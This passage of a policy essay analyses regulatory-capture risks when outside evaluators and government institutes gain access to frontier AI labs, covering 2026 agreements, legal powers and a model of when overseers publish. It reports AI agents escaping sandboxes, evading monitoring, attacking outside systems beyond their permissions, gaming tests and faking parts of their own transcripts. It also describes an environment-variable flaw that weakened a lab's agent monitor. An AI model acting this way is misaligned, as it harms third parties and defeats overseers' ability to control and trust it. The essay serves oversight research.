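# Regulatory capture risks in access-based oversight of frontier AI labs

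## Who looks inside AI companies, and what regulatory capture means

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry's influence steers its oversight away from the public interest and towards the industry's own. Economists and political scientists have studied it since the 1970s, mostly in older industries such as trucking, banking and nuclear power. It is now relevant to frontier AI developers, also called labs, which train the most capable AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. During 2026, some labs began giving outsiders access to their unreleased models, internal systems, records and staff. This kind of oversight depends on the company's day-to-day cooperation, and the overseers learn much of what they know from the company itself.

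The people who look inside AI companies may work for a government or a private organisation. A testing institute is a government body that tests AI models. An inspector is a government employee who examines a developer from the inside, on site or remotely. An embedded evaluator belongs to an independent, non-government organisation and works inside a developer under an agreement with it. Embedded evaluators did most of the publicly known examination inside developers from 2026. Evidence about them applies only partly to inspectors, because inspectors work for the government and may have legal authority to back their requests.

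### Why overseers want inside access

Until recently, outside evaluators usually tested an AI model through an API, a connection that let them send the model tasks and receive its answers. The developer supplied a version of the model before release, and the evaluators never saw the company's own systems. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers also use their most capable models internally to write code, run experiments, and help train, test and monitor other models. The risk depends on the tasks the company gives these models, the permissions they hold and the monitoring around them, none of which an evaluator can see through an API.

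In July 2026, during internal testing at OpenAI, models broke out of their sandbox (a closed environment for running them safely), evaded the company's monitoring and compromised the live systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Anthropic then disclosed three incidents in which its own models had reached the internet through misconfigured test environments during cybersecurity tests and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Reports of a similar failure at Meta followed in August. The weaknesses were in each company's containment and monitoring, which a test of the model alone would not have examined.

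METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined the system Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents at work inside the company. METR found that changing a single environment variable, a setting on the machine where an agent runs, caused the system to misclassify the agent's activity and made it much less likely to monitor that activity. Charnock and colleagues report that METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. A developer could build a copy of its systems for outsiders to probe remotely, but the outsiders would have to trust that the copy was accurate and up to date.

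Access to staff also matters because employees may tell an evaluator in casual conversation what they would not put in a document, including worries they have not raised with management. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, gave the practical reason in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026): "They help you find your blind spots." Developers benefit from on-site access too, since an evaluator who works on a company laptop in a company room is less likely to leak secrets than one who logs in from elsewhere.

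US law already provides for on-site examination of nuclear plants, banks and meat producers, and Charnock and colleagues use those industries as models for AI oversight.

### What each overseer can legally demand

The UK AI Security Institute began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and became a model for similar bodies elsewhere. Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, compared it with its American and Japanese counterparts and found that all three were technical government bodies with no regulatory powers. Without such powers, the UK institute sees only what developers agree to show it. It has described an approach that would go beyond a single test before release, testing at intervals across a model's whole life, including during training, whenever a model passes the previous best on general benchmarks. This would require developers to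 grant access when they have no product to announce and may not want outside testers.

The American counterpart began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI in general. NIST, the federal standards agency that houses the centre, describes its mandate in *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The centre is to make voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, and to lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, such as help with cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons. NIST lists no power to compel a developer to do anything. The centre is also to be industry's "primary point of contact" in the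 federal government and to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. Its mandate therefore includes both examining the companies and representing their interests abroad.

Unlike the other bodies, the EU AI Office is a regulator. Under Articles 91 to 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission, acting through the Office, can require documents and information from the provider of a general-purpose model. If the documents do not settle whether the provider complies with the law, or if the Office needs to investigate a serious risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access through an API or by other technical means, including access to source code. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The power to impose these fines dates from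 August 2026. This is statutory access, meaning the law obliges a developer to give it. It covers the model and documents about it, but the articles give the Office no right to station staff in a developer's offices.

Charnock and colleagues describe duties that two American states have added. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services their own summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of AI, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire a third party each year to audit their compliance with its requirements. Neither duty puts a government inspector inside the company.

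An embedded evaluator has no legal power beyond its contract. The developer grants access voluntarily and can narrow or end it. Yet embedded evaluators have seen internal monitoring systems and records that testing through an API does not reach. The bodies with the strongest legal powers are therefore not the ones with the closest view of a developer's daily work.

### The events of 2026

METR's work at Anthropic was the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems. One METR employee spent three weeks red-teaming part of Anthropic's agent monitoring (attacking it to find weaknesses) and found several weaknesses that Anthropic had not known about. METR's account of the exercise is dated 26 March 2026.

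The second assessment investigated how OpenAI's models had behaved during an accident, the Hugging Face break-in. METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, worked on site at OpenAI for six days in July and August. They could ask how OpenAI had assembled the data they were given, and they requested a fuller set of transcripts when the first proved limited. But they could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They also had far too little time and staff to review all the material, so they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

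On 12 September, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was giving outside evaluators permanent access to the company's safety practices. The announcement accompanied an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which mainly argued that developers should slow the improvement of their models so that work on safety could keep up. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" the same day. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft supported the idea in general terms.

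The White House followed on 29 September with a set of voluntary commitments, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Its four points centre on independent audits and internal controls. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, interprets the accord as a decision to leave the largest developers to regulate themselves. An evaluator can cite a morally binding commitment to a reluctant company but cannot enforce it in court.

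OpenAI named its first embedded assessors on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. There are four, with different jobs:

- Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to study whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes this access as "scoped".
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.
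- Transluce will spend six weeks, starting in early December, on the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, which check for behaviour such as deception.
- Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

The terms fall short of Altman's pledge. Transluce, one of the four assessors, acknowledges in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, notes that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House Accord and did not mention the earlier, stronger pledge. Mowshowitz, an AI commentator who is often harshly critical of the labs, still welcomes the choice of assessors and OpenAI's decision to act voluntarily.

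In the same month, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for legislation, including one on evaluators inside labs. A law based on these principles would require labs to provide access they now give voluntarily. Congress had not passed such a law by the start of December.

### What counts as capture

The economist George Stigler gave the idea its modern form in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries, as a rule, obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit, whereas many economists had seen it as a remedy for market failures, if often a clumsy one. A government can do things for an industry that its firms cannot do themselves, such as pay subsidies, keep out new competitors or fix prices. A few firms with a lot at stake will organise to get these favours, while members of the public mostly do not organise against them because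 each loses only a little. Stigler looked for this pattern in US states' truck weight limits and in occupational licensing.

Even if capture is that common, an industry's gain from a rule does not prove that it captured the regulator, because the rule may also serve everyone else. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), edited by Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, therefore says that capture occurs when an industry, by its own intent and action, repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own, either in the writing of the law or in its application.

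Their test for capture has three parts, all of which must be met. Anyone alleging capture must first give an account of the public interest that is open to challenge and can be used to judge the regulator's actions. They must then show that policy shifted away from that interest and towards what the industry wanted. Last, they must show that the industry acted to cause the shift, and that its action could plausibly have done so. The third part is the hardest to show, because influence seldom leaves a record and regulators have their own reasons for most of what they do.

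Carpenter and Moss also separate degrees of capture. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation or with a wholly new agency. Under weak capture, industry influence makes regulation less effective, but the public still gains on balance. The distinction matters for AI because a compromised evaluator may be the only outsider with access to a company. Whether such an evaluator is better than none depends on how much others rely on its findings. A lenient report does little damage if nobody trusts it, but it could do a lot if it reassures a legislature.

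The test needs adjusting for embedded evaluators, who make no rules and issue no licences. Companies can influence what these evaluators examine, conclude and publish, and they have a motive to do so. NPR reported that an outside assessment of how far Anthropic uses AI to speed up its own research had already led to calls for new regulation. A developer that reads such a report before the public does has an interest in its wording.

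Assessments of OpenAI's programme depend heavily on the baseline. Compared with Altman's September pledge, the terms of access shifted in OpenAI's favour, and OpenAI itself made the change. Compared with the usual practice a year earlier, when evaluators mostly tested models through an API, the November agreements are a clear advance. Neither comparison shows that an evaluator changed a judgement to please OpenAI. Many of the researchers NPR interviewed think the company has not kept its promise, but one can agree with them without calling the result capture. OpenAI told NPR that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

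Several other things look like capture from outside. The simplest is honest agreement, since an evaluator can report that a safeguard works because it does. To distinguish honest agreement from capture, someone else has to see the evidence and judge whether it supports the conclusion, which confidentiality often prevents.

A lack of resources can produce the same timid or incomplete reports as capture, without any industry influence. Araujo and colleagues put the American institute's funding at $10 million for 2024 and 2025, with around a dozen staff, while the British one had about £100 million to last until 2030. *Evaluation Awareness*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, finds that Apollo Research, METR and the US centre lack the time and model access to test rigorously for models that behave differently when they detect a test. A diagnosis of capture has to separate these two shortages.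 The shortage of time is partly due to limited money and staff. Developers control model access, however, and a developer that withholds it to avoid a bad finding is exerting the kind of influence that Carpenter and Moss require for a diagnosis of capture. The six days at OpenAI probably involved some of both shortages.

Political interference is also often confused with capture. CAISI's duty to resist foreign regulation benefits American developers, and the White House, which controls the centre, could also help a company by pressing CAISI to go easy on it. But an elected government may favour an industry because it believes in the industry, wants to beat China or dislikes regulation. On Carpenter and Moss's test, this is capture only if the companies caused the policy. The remedies also differ, because rules on gifts and second jobs protect an inspector from the company's influence but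 not from a minister's.

### Early studies of capture in AI policy

Wei and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts about the United States for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, the first substantial study of regulatory capture in AI. They asked which policy outcomes would amount to capture, which companies and other industry actors were influencing policy, and how. The experts worried mainly about a lack of regulation, weak regulation, and rules that stress some goals at the expense of others.

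The channels of influence that interviewees named most often were agenda-setting, or deciding which questions policymakers take up (15 of 17 interviews), and advocacy such as lobbying (13). Academic capture, where industry gains influence over researchers, came up in 10 interviews, and information management, or controlling what policymakers learn, came up in 9. Cultural capture through status, meaning deference to people of high standing, and media capture each came up in 7.

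These figures count the interviews in which an expert raised a channel, not how strong the channel is. The gap between 15 and 7 may only reflect that lobbying over an agenda is easier to see than deference. Under Carpenter and Moss's test, the study gathers informed suspicion about the third part, industry action, but does not trace a particular decision to a particular company. It also predates embedded assessment, so it covers policymaking in Washington. Two of the less common answers, information management and status, seem likely to matter more once the overseer works inside the company.

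Metcalf (2025), in *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture*, argues that the best-known proposals for regulating AI themselves show many of the signs of likely capture. Metcalf fears regulation that serves incumbents, whereas the experts in Wei and colleagues' study feared too little regulation. Metcalf's concern is closer to Stigler's worry that established firms use the power of the state to protect their own position. Amodei writes that Anthropic's advocacy of regulation has itself drawn the charge of regulatory capture. Both fears can apply to access-based oversight. A duty to host evaluators could be so weak that it changes nothing, or so expensive that only the largest developers can meet it.

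Neither study observed an overseer at work inside a developer. In 2026, a few written terms and first-hand accounts from evaluators who have been inside became available, and they make it possible to look for the specific points where a company could apply pressure. Access is the most obvious, since a developer that grants it by agreement can withdraw it, and an evaluator who hopes to return has a reason to be agreeable. Once inside, the overseer depends on the developer for information and may see only what the developer chooses to show. After months of working with the company, an overseer may adopt its outlook, which people call going native. Staff move between developers and the bodies that oversee them, and some have a financial interest in the outcome. A company that selects or pays its own evaluator can favour a lenient one. In government, overseers report their findings to superiors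 who may prefer not to hear them. Confidentiality can also keep the public from learning what the overseer found and from judging whether the overseer did the job.

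## Access that depends on the developer's goodwill

Voluntary access can make an overseer lenient even if the developer never asks for leniency, partly because the access is valuable to the overseer. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. An organisation that studies such problems needs to work inside a developer. Apollo Research had also run joint projects with OpenAI before the November agreement, including a test of training meant to stop models from scheming, or covertly working against their developers. Losing access would mean losing future research as well as future assessments.

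The developer can take the access away. OpenAI's *Early Access Terms* (2024), written for outside safety researchers testing forthcoming models through the API, made that access "subject to change, interruption, and cancellation". Embedded evaluators negotiate their own agreements and get better protection. But a developer that dislikes a report can restrict access without cancelling it, by offering a shorter assessment next time, answering questions more slowly, or raising a security objection to the next request. Any of these may have an innocent explanation, so the evaluator may never learn whether the report was the cause.

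The evaluator knows while drafting that the developer decides whether to renew access. "The monitoring failed" becomes "the monitoring could be more robust", and a doubt moves from the summary to an appendix. Whoever makes these changes may sincerely see them as courtesy, or as proper caution about limited evidence. Nobody at the developer has threatened anyone. This makes Carpenter and Moss's test of capture hard to apply, because it requires an action by the industry, and the only action here may have been negotiating an agreement that leaves renewal to the developer.

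### When an overseer would publish

A simple calculation shows what the overseer is weighing. Let V be the value to the overseer of a year's access. Let δ, the discount factor, be a number between 0 and 1 by which the overseer multiplies anything that comes a year later. Next year's access is then worth δV today, the following year's δ²V, and so on, and the whole series adds up to δV/(1−δ). If publishing an adverse finding would end the access with probability p, the expected loss is p times that sum. Let B be everything the overseer gains by publishing, including the benefit to the public if it cares about that. It publishes only if

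B > p·δV/(1−δ).

If a year of access is worth V = 1 and δ = 0.9, all future access is worth 0.9/0.1, or 9. An overseer that puts the chance p of losing that access at 30% will publish only if B exceeds 2.7, the value of almost three years of access. If it puts the chance at 2%, the threshold falls to 0.18, or about nine weeks of access. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured p or V for a real evaluator.

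The overseer acts on its own estimate of p, so a developer that would never retaliate still gets gentler reports if the overseer suspects it might.

The overseer can also soften a finding rather than publish it bluntly or withhold it. Suppose a blunt version is worth 2 to the overseer and carries a 30% risk of losing access, while a mild version is worth 1 and carries a 5% risk. The blunt version falls short of its threshold of 2.7, but the mild version is well above its threshold of 0.45, so the overseer publishes the mild version. Dependence should therefore lead to diluted reports more often than missing ones, and diluted reports are much harder for outsiders to spot.

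The developer can also withdraw only part of an overseer's access. A 90% chance of losing a third of it deters as much as a 30% chance of losing all of it, and the smaller penalty attracts less attention.

An overseer has more to lose when it expects its access to last. If it expects only a 50% chance each year that its access will continue, whatever it writes, δ effectively drops from 0.9 to 0.45, and the threshold at p = 0.3 drops from 2.7 to about 0.25. An evaluator on a one-off job has little to lose. The permanent access that Amodei promised is worth far more, so the fear of losing it could soften reports more, unless the terms also make removal unlikely.

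The calculation takes the finding as given, but an overseer that fears a bad result may avoid looking for one. It leaves out the damage that lenient reports do to an evaluator's reputation, and the developer's interest in a credible endorsement. It also treats the overseer's values as fixed, though months inside a company may change them. It does not assume that the overseer is selfish, since an evaluator that cares only about public safety may still withhold criticism now to keep its access for next year, when the model may be more dangerous.

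### The terms of OpenAI's agreements

OpenAI set out its own framework for outside assessors before it signed anything. On 22 September, ten days after Altman's pledge, it published four areas and seven principles for them to work to, including time to fix findings before publication, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. Eight days later, Apollo Research warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that without the necessary access, enough resources and some influence on decisions, embedded evaluations "may not amount to much".

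In the November agreements, OpenAI offered assessors "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each assessment needed. According to the details Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo is to examine four claims in two stages: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. For the first stage, OpenAI promised selected models and training checkpoints (saved versions of a model in training), relevant training data, monitoring records, and researchers who could explain them.

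OpenAI chose the training run for METR's first assessment. METR sets its own priorities for studying that run and can keep revising its searches and experiments, within the agreed access and resources.

Transluce has published the fullest access terms. Its staff can use a handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, and read selected alignment tests and a large number of transcripts. It can request more access during the work, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI declined and how that affected its conclusions. It can take a dispute to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee is independent of management but still part of OpenAI's governance.

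Charnock and colleagues recommend the opposite default, in which the developer gives an evaluator whatever it asks for unless there is a specific reason to refuse, and tells the evaluator that reason. Transluce's published terms include no duty to give reasons. Under the recommended rule, a developer that wanted to punish a critical evaluator would at least have to invent a justification, which the evaluator could contest.

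Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot in early 2027 with a fuller assessment and "broader and deeper" access, but they have not settled the details. Transluce may therefore be writing its first report while OpenAI decides how much access to give it next. This is the situation in the calculation, with a large V when the report is published. Nothing suggests that this has influenced Transluce, which only began work in December, and its promise to list refusals was a sensible precaution.

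These terms differ most clearly from Altman's "employee-like access" in their rules on talking to staff. NPR reported that Apollo's assessors can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. According to Von Arx of Nightingale, only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees at all, and none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that no standards yet exist for this kind of work. Lama Ahmad, who leads frontier assurance at OpenAI, said the access was deep and covered some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

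"Employee-like" is a loose phrase, since many employees cannot see everything either. Charnock and colleagues define it more precisely as parity with staff who do similar risk assessments, or with senior alignment researchers. Access limited to a list of approved contacts, without Slack, clearly falls short of that standard. Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for the two groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack, called the pledge "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly. Korbak was in a good position to know, but OpenAI had recently fired him, so he may have had a grievance.

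### The dispute with Apollo

Less than three weeks after the announcement, Apollo and OpenAI disagreed publicly about the scope of the assessment. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote on social media that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope as "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called the statement a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo" and said OpenAI was disappointed at an attempt to influence its decision during the talks (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). The talks were still going on as of 5 December.

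OpenAI's announcement partly supports Meinke, because it mentioned models and checkpoints in the plural and evidence from training, testing and internal use. It also partly supports Chen's word "initial", because it described two stages and listed resources only for the first. Both accounts could be accurate if OpenAI offered narrow access at first and left the decision about widening it for later. The word "selected" in the announcement gave OpenAI plenty of room to do so. Nightingale sided with Apollo, saying in a memo that the access was less than OpenAI had announced and "insufficient to assess the claims scoped for Apollo's assessment".

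According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo had earlier said that the pilot's terms did not meet its standard for a credible embedded evaluation. It went ahead anyway. That was reasonable if it expected the terms to improve, but it also shows how hard it is for a specialist evaluator to turn down inside access.

Apollo criticised OpenAI while its access was still under negotiation, which is consistent with the dependence argument. Narrow access is worth less, so an evaluator risks less by complaining about it. If the offer has shrunk to 0.3 of its former value, the threshold at p = 0.3 falls from 2.7 to 0.81. Apollo was also complaining about access, and had not yet reported anything adverse about OpenAI's models. It would face a harder test if it got good access and then found something serious.

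Other evaluators will have noticed that a public complaint annoyed the people who decide on access, even though Chen's reply was not a threat. They will learn more from the outcome. If OpenAI widens Apollo's scope, they can conclude that complaining publicly works.

### What happened after METR's criticism

In April 2025, METR said publicly that it had relatively little time to test OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, and reported that o3 tended to manipulate tests in its own favour. TechCrunch covered the complaint in *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, and OpenAI rejected the suggestion that it was compromising on safety. A few months later, OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that surveys developers on their safety practices, that assessors had received early checkpoints of o3 as well as the final launch candidates. The two accounts are compatible,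 because a developer can provide the right models and still allow too little time to test them.

OpenAI kept working with METR after the complaint. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists its assessments since 2023 and marks which ones involved the company. The later ones include partnerships on GPT-5 in August 2025, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November and GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. For Sol, METR (2026) received the model's raw chain of thought (its written reasoning) and a version without the usual safeguards, though OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the resulting post. OpenAI then gave METR access to investigate the Hugging Face incident and chose it again in November.

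Anthropic's behaviour supports the same conclusion. METR found previously unknown weaknesses in its agent monitoring in March 2026, and by September Anthropic was working with METR on an assessment of Claude Opus 5.5 and promising outside evaluators a permanent place. But Anthropic had invited METR to look for weaknesses it could fix, so the bad news was easy to accept. A report that Anthropic should not have trained a model at all would be a much harder test of its tolerance for criticism.

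These cases suggest that p is low for moderate criticism from a well-known evaluator. They are weak evidence about harsh criticism, because the record contains only what evaluators decided to publish. If evaluators publish criticism only when they judge it safe, outsiders will see very little retaliation, even if it would be common after a damaging report. METR is also prominent enough that journalists would notice if a developer stopped working with it, but a developer could drop a small organisation from its list of partners without anyone asking why.

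Evaluators' dependence on developers is partly technical. METR's list includes three assessments without company involvement, all of Chinese models from DeepSeek or Qwen, whose weights anyone can download. An evaluator can test an open-weight model without the developer's permission, but still needs it to see how the developer trains, monitors and uses its models internally.

### Government testing institutes

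A government institute has its own budget, but it needs developers to supply the unreleased models it was set up to test. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, leading companies agreed in principle that governments should test their models before release. Politico reported in April 2024 that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had not yet given the UK institute this access. In August 2024, the US institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release, and by the end of the year the two institutes had jointly tested a model from each company.

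Access then became more routine and, in some cases, deeper. OpenAI listed both governments' institutes among the bodies it had worked with in its answers to the Future of Life Institute. By the summer of 2026, the UK institute was testing OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with the filters that block help with hacking, called cyber classifiers, switched off. An overseer can learn more about a model's underlying abilities from this kind of testing than from testing the public version.

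It is much harder to establish what developers have withheld, apart from the limited model access that IAPS noted at the American centre. Neither institute is known to have published a list of refused requests like the one Transluce has promised. A developer that refuses a government request therefore runs less risk of public criticism than one that refuses Transluce.

In a cyber evaluation that began on 25 July of the same summer, AI agents went beyond the systems they had permission to attack. OpenAI says the institute told it on 3 August and identified 19 such events, two involving GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest another lab's models. The institute had given the agents live internet access and disabled the classifiers, so the incident raised questions about its own precautions as well as the models' conduct. It nevertheless published an investigation in October that dealt with Anthropic's Claude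 Mythos 5, and neither developer is known to have reduced the institute's access in response. This is modest evidence that a government institute can publish bad news about the developers that give it access, because it is only one case and the institute could hardly have kept quiet about an incident that reached real outside systems.

The public record is thinner for the American centre. In September 2025 it published a sharply critical evaluation of DeepSeek, whose cooperation it did not need. This is consistent with the dependence argument, but politics could explain it equally well, since the centre's mandate favours American technology over foreign rivals. A clearer test would be whether the centre publishes an equally critical report on an American developer that supplies it with unreleased models.

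Governments have leverage that METR and Apollo lack. Shutting out a government institute gives legislators a reason to make access compulsory, and a developer may also want government contracts. Both pressures should lower p for an institute whose ministers support it, but they offer less protection if the ministers are courting the same companies.

### What discourages a developer from retaliating

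Refusing access damages a developer's reputation, especially if the developer uses outside evaluation as an argument against regulation. Faisal notes that OpenAI has resisted government-led oversight, arguing that the government lacks the expertise, and has pointed to third-party assessment as the alternative. Each public dispute with an assessor weakens that argument. When Axios asked OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, about Apollo's complaint, she said the company had "walked the walk" on safety. Still, concern for its reputation restrains a developer only where outsiders can see what it has done, and they will struggle to judge whether a given set of checkpoints was enough.

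Evaluators can make refusals public. Transluce's promised list would do this, and what Apollo calls its "meta-transparency" rights let it publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. A developer that knows a refusal will be published has less to gain from quietly punishing an evaluator, so p should fall. This is probably the most useful protection in the 2026 agreements, and it takes little effort. But an evaluator can list only refusals of what it thought to request, and the list leaves out slow or unhelpful answers. The right to publish the list also comes from the agreement, so a developer could negotiate it out of the next one.

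Competition between developers may also help. Altman made his pledge the same day Anthropic announced its own, and he probably would not have moved so fast without that competition. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), several developers each gave METR access to their most capable internal models and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. An evaluator with three equally valuable hosts loses only a third of its access if one ends the relationship, and its threshold at p = 0.3 drops from 2.7 to 0.9.

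That figure is probably too optimistic. An evaluator cannot learn what is happening inside OpenAI from its access to Anthropic, so losing access to OpenAI is a total loss for anyone trying to assess OpenAI. Other developers might also notice that an evaluator is harsh and become more guarded. Evaluators also compete with one another. OpenAI has four assessors and could give more work to whichever it finds easiest to deal with. Competition among developers protects evaluators best when the developers want a reputation for openness more than favourable reports, which seems to have been only partly true in late 2026.

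### Access as a legal right

In older industries, inspectors' access is set by law rather than left to the company. Under 10 C.F.R. 50.70, the holder of a nuclear plant licence must let inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission examine its premises, records and activities, and must provide resident inspectors with rent-free office space. Once inspectors have met the plant's security and radiation-safety requirements, the licence holder must give them immediate access equivalent to that of regular employees. Its staff may not announce an inspector's arrival unless the inspector asks them to. Nuclear inspectors therefore have by law roughly the access that Altman promised AI evaluators in a post on X.

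The banking statute, 12 U.S.C. 481, gives the overseer control of timing and scope. The Comptroller of the Currency, who supervises national banks, appoints examiners and sends them as often as the Comptroller thinks necessary. Examiners can examine all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. A bank that disliked last year's report cannot shorten this year's examination.

The EU's AI Act gives the AI Office a narrower right of access, which does not extend to the premises. The Office must state its reasons when it demands documents or access to a model, and the law lets it open a "structured dialogue" with the provider before making a formal request. Charnock and colleagues note that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models also requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test their models. But the code does not give any particular evaluator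 a right of access, so a developer can still drop one that falls out of favour. The annual audit required in Illinois has the same weakness if the developer picks the auditor.

A legal right to access reduces an overseer's dependence on the developer's goodwill but does not end it, because the overseer also needs things that the law cannot easily compel. METR used specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure to find one of the flaws in the company's monitoring, and an outsider acquires such knowledge fastest from engineers willing to explain it. A resentful company can answer each question truthfully and volunteer nothing. Suppose the law secures 60% of the value of access and cooperation supplies the other 40%. If a critical report still has a 30% chance of ending that cooperation for good, the threshold is 0.3 × 0.4 × 9, or 1.08, which is well below 2.7 but not close to zero.

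In practice the figure may be lower still, because regulators can penalise companies that obstruct them. A bank that stops cooperating can expect longer and more frequent examinations, and a nuclear plant cannot operate without its licence. Companies in those industries therefore have strong reasons to keep their inspectors' goodwill, so each side depends on the other. AI developers, by contrast, need no licence to train a model. The European Commission has considerable leverage because it can fine a provider or require it to restrict or withdraw a model, but a developer might decide that a fine would harm it less than the regulator's findings would.

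## What inspectors can and cannot find out for themselves

An overseer with a legal right of access may still see mostly what the developer shows it. The developer keeps the records and usually decides which ones to hand over. It also helps define the overseer's questions and often supplies the computers and software used to answer them. Outsiders have to guess which questions would be awkward for the developer, whose engineers already know. This can all happen without dishonesty, since an engineer preparing for a visit will collect the files that seem relevant, and those tend to be the ones the company has already examined.

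### Who chooses the sample

Suppose a developer has put a new model through 20 long test runs, and the model behaved dangerously in 3 of them. An inspector has time to read 5. If the inspector picks those 5 at random, the chance of missing all three dangerous runs is

C(17,5) / C(20,5) = 6,188 / 15,504 ≈ 0.40,

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The inspector therefore finds at least one dangerous run with a probability of about 60%. If the developer picks the 5, the probability can be zero. The developer could even hand over 17 runs without including a dangerous one, whereas an inspector choosing at random needs only 12 for a 95% chance of finding one.

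Random choice works only if the inspector draws from a complete list. Suppose the developer first sets aside 10 of the 20 runs as technical failures, and the three dangerous ones are among them. Any draw from the other 10 will miss them. This could easily happen by accident, because a model that attacks its test environment may crash it, making the run look like a technical failure.

The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in ran into this problem even though OpenAI was cooperative. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe the work in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The three of them, two from METR and one from Redwood, did it over six days and three visits. OpenAI first gave them about 80 transcripts, each recording one AI agent's actions and reasoning. When they asked for more, OpenAI added about 200, along with the full contents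 of a message board the agents had used to coordinate. The message board contents arrived late on the last day of the first visit.

OpenAI had found these transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's domain. Such a search mainly finds activity that resembles what the company already knows about. To find out how much was missing, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the message board and looked for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen concerned the attack, and the investigators could trace only three of those to a transcript they held. OpenAI repeated the check on about 300 attack messages and traced a quarter of them. After allowing for some missed matches, it estimated that the transcripts contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

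OpenAI had earlier chosen to proceed with incomplete data because assembling a full set would have taken much longer. After the investigators reported how much was missing, OpenAI invited them back and gave them 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had. This time OpenAI selected every agent that had interacted with the main message board, a simple rule similar to one the investigators had proposed. The investigators then estimated that they had slightly over 90% of the activity.

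The extra data and time changed the findings. On the third visit, the investigators learned that some agents had succeeded in faking parts of their own transcripts, which an earlier search for deception had missed. The fakes were all small and appeared in about 7% of the transcripts. If the work had stopped after the planned two days, the published report would have rested on less than a third of the relevant activity. The investigators would have disclosed this limit, as they did in their drafts, but they would not have known about the faked records.

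What the investigators could learn also depended on the seven questions they agreed with OpenAI. Six resembled questions METR had already published for investigations of this kind, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the design of the test had contributed to the misbehaviour. The agreement left out whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the intrusion had gone and whether the planned fixes were adequate. It also ended the period under study on 13 July, which excluded a later episode in which agents compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure.

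### Information capture

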